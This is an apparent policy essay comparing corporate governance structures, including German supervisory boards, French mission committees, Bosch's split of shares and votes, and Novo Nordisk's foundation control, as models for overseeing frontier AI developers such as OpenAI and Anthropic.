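In September 2024, a Munich court ordered former Wirecard board members to pay €140 million in damages. The case concerned an unsecured €100 million loan and a €100 million bond purchase, according to Baker McKenzie's *Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million* (2025). Stefan Klestil, the former deputy chair of the supervisory board, was a defendant but did not have to pay. His spokesperson said the decision showed that supervisory boards are "ultimately powerless" when executives deliberately bypass them, according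 to Payment Expert's *Wirecard bosses ordered to pay 140m* (2024).

That is too generous to the supervisors. Determined fraudsters can deceive a diligent board for a while, but these supervisors had years of public accusations to investigate. Mondaq's *Increased liability for board members* reports that, in the same judgment, the court also held that a supervisory board must adapt its oversight once managers have breached their duties.

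Wirecard's supervisory board had no employee representatives, so its failure is little evidence of whether they help. Volkswagen's supervisory board had ten, but it still missed the software used to cheat on diesel emissions tests until American regulators exposed it in 2015. Employee representatives may know a factory well without knowing what a small group of engineers has written into an engine's code.

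Germany responded to the Wirecard scandal by requiring an audit committee at listed companies, banks and insurers. Through the committee's chair, each member can now get information directly from the heads of departments responsible for matters the committee oversees. The management board must be told of such requests promptly. Bergdolt had wanted the law to require regular reports, because a special request suggests distrust and supervisors may hesitate to make one.

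Regular reports would also suit OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A monthly list of every unexplained event in testing would give the committee's specialists a chance to recognize warnings that staff had missed, like those before the attack on Hugging Face. A right to question the head of model testing, by contrast, would help only if the committee already suspected a problem.

### A proposed Artificial Intelligence Corporation

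Harrison Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note in the Brooklyn Law Review, proposes that Delaware adapt the German system for AI developers. Carter identifies three failures in current arrangements: boards cannot hold management to account, the need for enormous capital distorts who has power, and nobody can enforce safety commitments against commercial pressure. Carter considers voluntary structures, including Anthropic's Trust, inadequate.

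Under the proposal, Delaware would create a new legal category, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation. Each company would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, each with clearly defined authority. AI systems would have to pass "development gates", and the companies' obligations would come from the statute instead of their own promises.

American lawyers have discussed adopting the German model for more than 50 years. *Reform of the Structure of the American Corporation* (Schoenbaum and Lieser, 1973) considered it for companies in general. Carter's version is narrower and fits AI better because it relies on technical expertise. German law requires listed companies to have supervisory board members who understand accounting and auditing, but accounting fraud is not the main danger at an AI developer.

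The development gates are the most promising part. A gate before a model's first large-scale internal use would add a checkpoint that OpenAI and Anthropic both lack. If a gate had also applied to restarting tests after a security incident, OpenAI would have needed the oversight board's approval for its decision of 7 July 2026 to resume its cyber evaluations.

The German model is less helpful on who should choose the overseers. Stockholders and employees elect German supervisors, and both groups may lose money when a company delays a product. If Delaware copied those elections, investors could pick the experts who were supposed to restrain them. Delaware would need someone else, such as a public agency or a panel of scientific bodies, to appoint at least some of the oversight board. However, an agency may be politically biased, and a panel may nominate people who hope to work in the industry.

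A statutory duty is harder to escape than a charter provision because stockholders cannot vote to remove it, but someone must still be able to enforce it. Delaware's PBC duties are statutory, and few stockholders can sue over them. The new law would be much stronger if Delaware's attorney general could sue a company that skipped a gate, and if the oversight board could ask a court to stop the work.

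Companies could also leave Delaware. In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated generally sets the rules for its boards, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* reports that about two-thirds of publicly traded American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and cites research finding that private companies in practice choose between Delaware and their home state. But xAI was first incorporated in Nevada, and Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package.

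Leaving Delaware would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation could probably block a move that reduced its rights, and the directors elected by Anthropic's Trust could refuse to propose one. The new law would therefore be most likely to bind the two companies that already have mission bodies, while a developer without one could leave once its board and stockholders agreed. Delaware also earns much of its revenue from incorporation fees, so its legislators have a reason not to pass a law that might drive companies away.

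A rule tied to what a company does would be more effective. California's SB 53 covers large developers wherever they are incorporated, and Congress could require an oversight board at any company that trains models above a certain capability. Germany's experience supports this approach because its rules on employee representation depend on legal form. Some growing companies there have become European companies (SEs) before reaching 2,000 employees, which can let them keep the smaller share of supervisory board seats that employees held at the time.

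Even under a well-drafted law, an oversight board with its own legal powers can still learn about the company mostly from the managers it oversees. Wirecard's supervisors failed because of this dependence. Delaware could reduce it by requiring the company to pay for technical staff whom the oversight board hires and dismisses.

### French mission committees and Danone

Since 2019, a French company has been able to call itself a *société à mission*, or mission-driven company, if its articles state a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives. It must also set up a mission committee, separate from its board, that includes at least one employee. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee. The committee can demand the documents it needs and make its own checks, and it reports to the stockholders every year.

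An independent outside body must also verify whether the company is meeting its objectives, normally at least every two years. If the verifier finds that it is not, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to stop the company from using the label. The court cannot use this procedure to order the company to meet its objectives. The committee has no power to block decisions or choose directors.

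The food company Danone adopted this status in June 2020, with more than 99% of votes cast in favor. Its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told stockholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the mission committee.

Danone's sales and share price suffered during the pandemic, and in November 2020 it announced up to 2,000 job cuts. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership, complaining that Danone had fallen behind its competitors. On 1 March 2021 the board decided to separate Faber's two roles and keep him as chairman, but two weeks later it removed him.

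The mission committee had no vote on Faber's dismissal. Even a veto over breaches of the mission might not have saved him, because Danone's objectives covered matters such as health and the environment, not who would lead the company. Danone also kept its mission status after he left. His dismissal is therefore weak evidence that investors defeated the mission, but it does show how little protection a monitoring committee gives an executive who accepts lower profits for the sake of a mission.

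The French system is better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's at checking what a company reports about itself. A verifier with access to internal records could confirm, for example, whether OpenAI had run the monitoring it described. But the French system's two years between checks would be too long for a fast-moving AI company.

### Bosch's separation of money and votes

Robert Bosch GmbH, a German maker of car parts, tools and appliances, has about 413,000 employees and no publicly traded shares. The percentages below come from Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026), except the figure for the family's small stake, which comes from Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

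| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation | About 94% | None |
| ERBO II, a nonprofit founded by the family | About 5% | None |
| Robert Bosch GmbH itself | About 1% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a trust company | 0.01% | About 93% |
| The Bosch family | 0.001% | About 7% |

The Robert Bosch Stiftung spends its dividends from Bosch on health, education and global issues, and its funding totaled €195 million in 2025. The foundation has no influence over the company's strategy. Its publication *The Bosch Constitution* explains that it transferred its votes to the Industrietreuhand because, as a charity, it does not engage in corporate activity.

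At Bosch, a grant-making charity holds most of the shares, and a separate body, the Industrietreuhand, holds most of the votes. The same arrangement would spare the OpenAI Foundation the conflict between protecting its grant budget and using its power over safety. Anthropic's Trust already resembles the Industrietreuhand because it elects directors but has no financial stake in the company.

The Industrietreuhand's task is to secure Bosch's long-term existence and financial independence, which differs from protecting the public from the company's products. It did not keep Bosch out of the diesel scandal. In 2019, German prosecutors fined the company €90 million for supervisory failures connected with the engine-control units it had supplied to Volkswagen and other carmakers.

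Bosch has also faced commercial pressure despite having no outside investors, because it still has to cover its costs. Its operating margin fell to 2% in 2025 after it set aside €2.7 billion for restructuring and job cuts, according to *Bosch Reports €91 Billion in Sales for 2025, Profits Under Pressure* (Pal, 2026).

### Novo Nordisk's new board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is publicly traded, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which holds about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes.

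In 2025 the foundation used that control. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its competitor Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than a third that year. The company's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted bigger changes. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two had failed to agree and that seven directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund. The directors who stayed were four elected by employees and one elected by stockholders, Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings.

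Stockholders elected the replacements on 14 November. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was a former chief executive of the company and also chaired the foundation. He said the old board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. When an analyst called the intervention "a bit of a coup", Sørensen rejected the word but said the foundation did not want to govern this way in future. He planned to stay as chair for only two or three years.

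The foundation replaced most of the board in just 24 days, which shows how much power a controlling foundation has when it is willing to act. It used this power to make the company move faster in a competitive market. The OpenAI Foundation could likewise use its right to appoint every director against a board that is too cautious, as well as one that is too reckless.

Sørensen's double role also resembles the overlap at OpenAI. A chair who leads both bodies can carry out the foundation's wishes quickly, but the foundation must then judge its own chair's performance. Sørensen did give up the chair of Novo Holdings, which named Lars Green to succeed him.

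### Firms that chose their own structure

Most research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, where they are unusually common. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that these companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. A widely quoted estimate from this work puts their chance of lasting 40 years at about 60%, compared with about 10% for other companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) had earlier compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those owned by foundations performed at least as well financially as the rest.

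These results are evidence against the concern that a company without profit-seeking owners will waste its money, but they do not show that foundation ownership causes the sixfold difference in survival. Founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already large and profitable. Families who care about continuity may also have managed cautiously for decades before the transfer. Researchers can compare companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot easily account for differences in founders' patience.

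Studies of board structure have the same problem. French companies have been free to choose between one board and two since 1966. Belot, Ginglinger, Slovin and Sushka (2014) found that those with two boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance, which suggests closer monitoring. But companies where insiders had more opportunity to enrich themselves were also more likely to choose two boards. Investors in these companies may have demanded closer monitoring anyway, and the second board may have been only one result.

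Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that large German companies with half of their supervisory seats reserved for employees traded at a 31% discount to those with a third. This comparison can be misleading because the law requires the larger share only above 2,000 employees, so the two groups also differ in size and related characteristics. Gorton and Schmid adjusted for such differences, but a gap of 31% is too large to attribute to board seats with much confidence.

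A change in German law allowed a better test. Stock corporations registered before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of their supervisory seats for employees, while most smaller ones registered afterward did not. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date, which were otherwise similar and had not chosen which rule applied to them. They found no effect on wages. Investment was, if anything, higher in companies with employee representatives, contrary to the fear that owners would invest less if they had to share control.

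This is the most convincing of these studies, but it covers board seats for employees at relatively small companies and does not measure harm to the public. None of the research shows whether a separate board prevents rare disasters. A company can perform well for 40 years and then cause a disaster, and there are far too few AI developers with mission bodies for a statistical comparison.

### Companies that need outside capital quickly

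Bosch spent €7.9 billion on research and €4.1 billion on plants and equipment in 2025, and it can pay for most of this from its own business. Anthropic raised more than $90 billion in its public offering alone. A frontier AI developer could not have grown that fast on retained profits, so it cannot realistically exclude nearly all outside owners as Bosch does.

Novo Nordisk is a closer model because it can sell ordinary shares while the foundation keeps most of the votes. *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* (Kelly, 2025) proposed a similar structure for OpenAI before its restructuring, in which stewards of the mission would hold shares that carried extra votes and could not be sold, while other shares could trade freely. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T share now serve much the same purpose, although they give the holder power over directors rather than a majority in every stockholder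 vote.

Special shares protect the mission body from dilution but not from the company's dependence on lenders and suppliers. The Danish foundations in Thomsen's research mostly own companies with little debt, which can get through a bad year without raising money. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it could struggle to meet its computing commitments, and its suppliers and new investors could demand changes to the Trust in exchange for further help, even though none of them can vote the Trust's share.

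Robert Bosch's heirs could set the terms themselves when they transferred a profitable company to charity, but an AI company has to agree on terms with investors while it still needs their money. It is most likely to secure strong rights for its mission body when several investors are competing to buy shares. The founders of a new AI company should therefore settle who appoints the body's members, what information they receive and who pays their staff before the company commits to large computing contracts.
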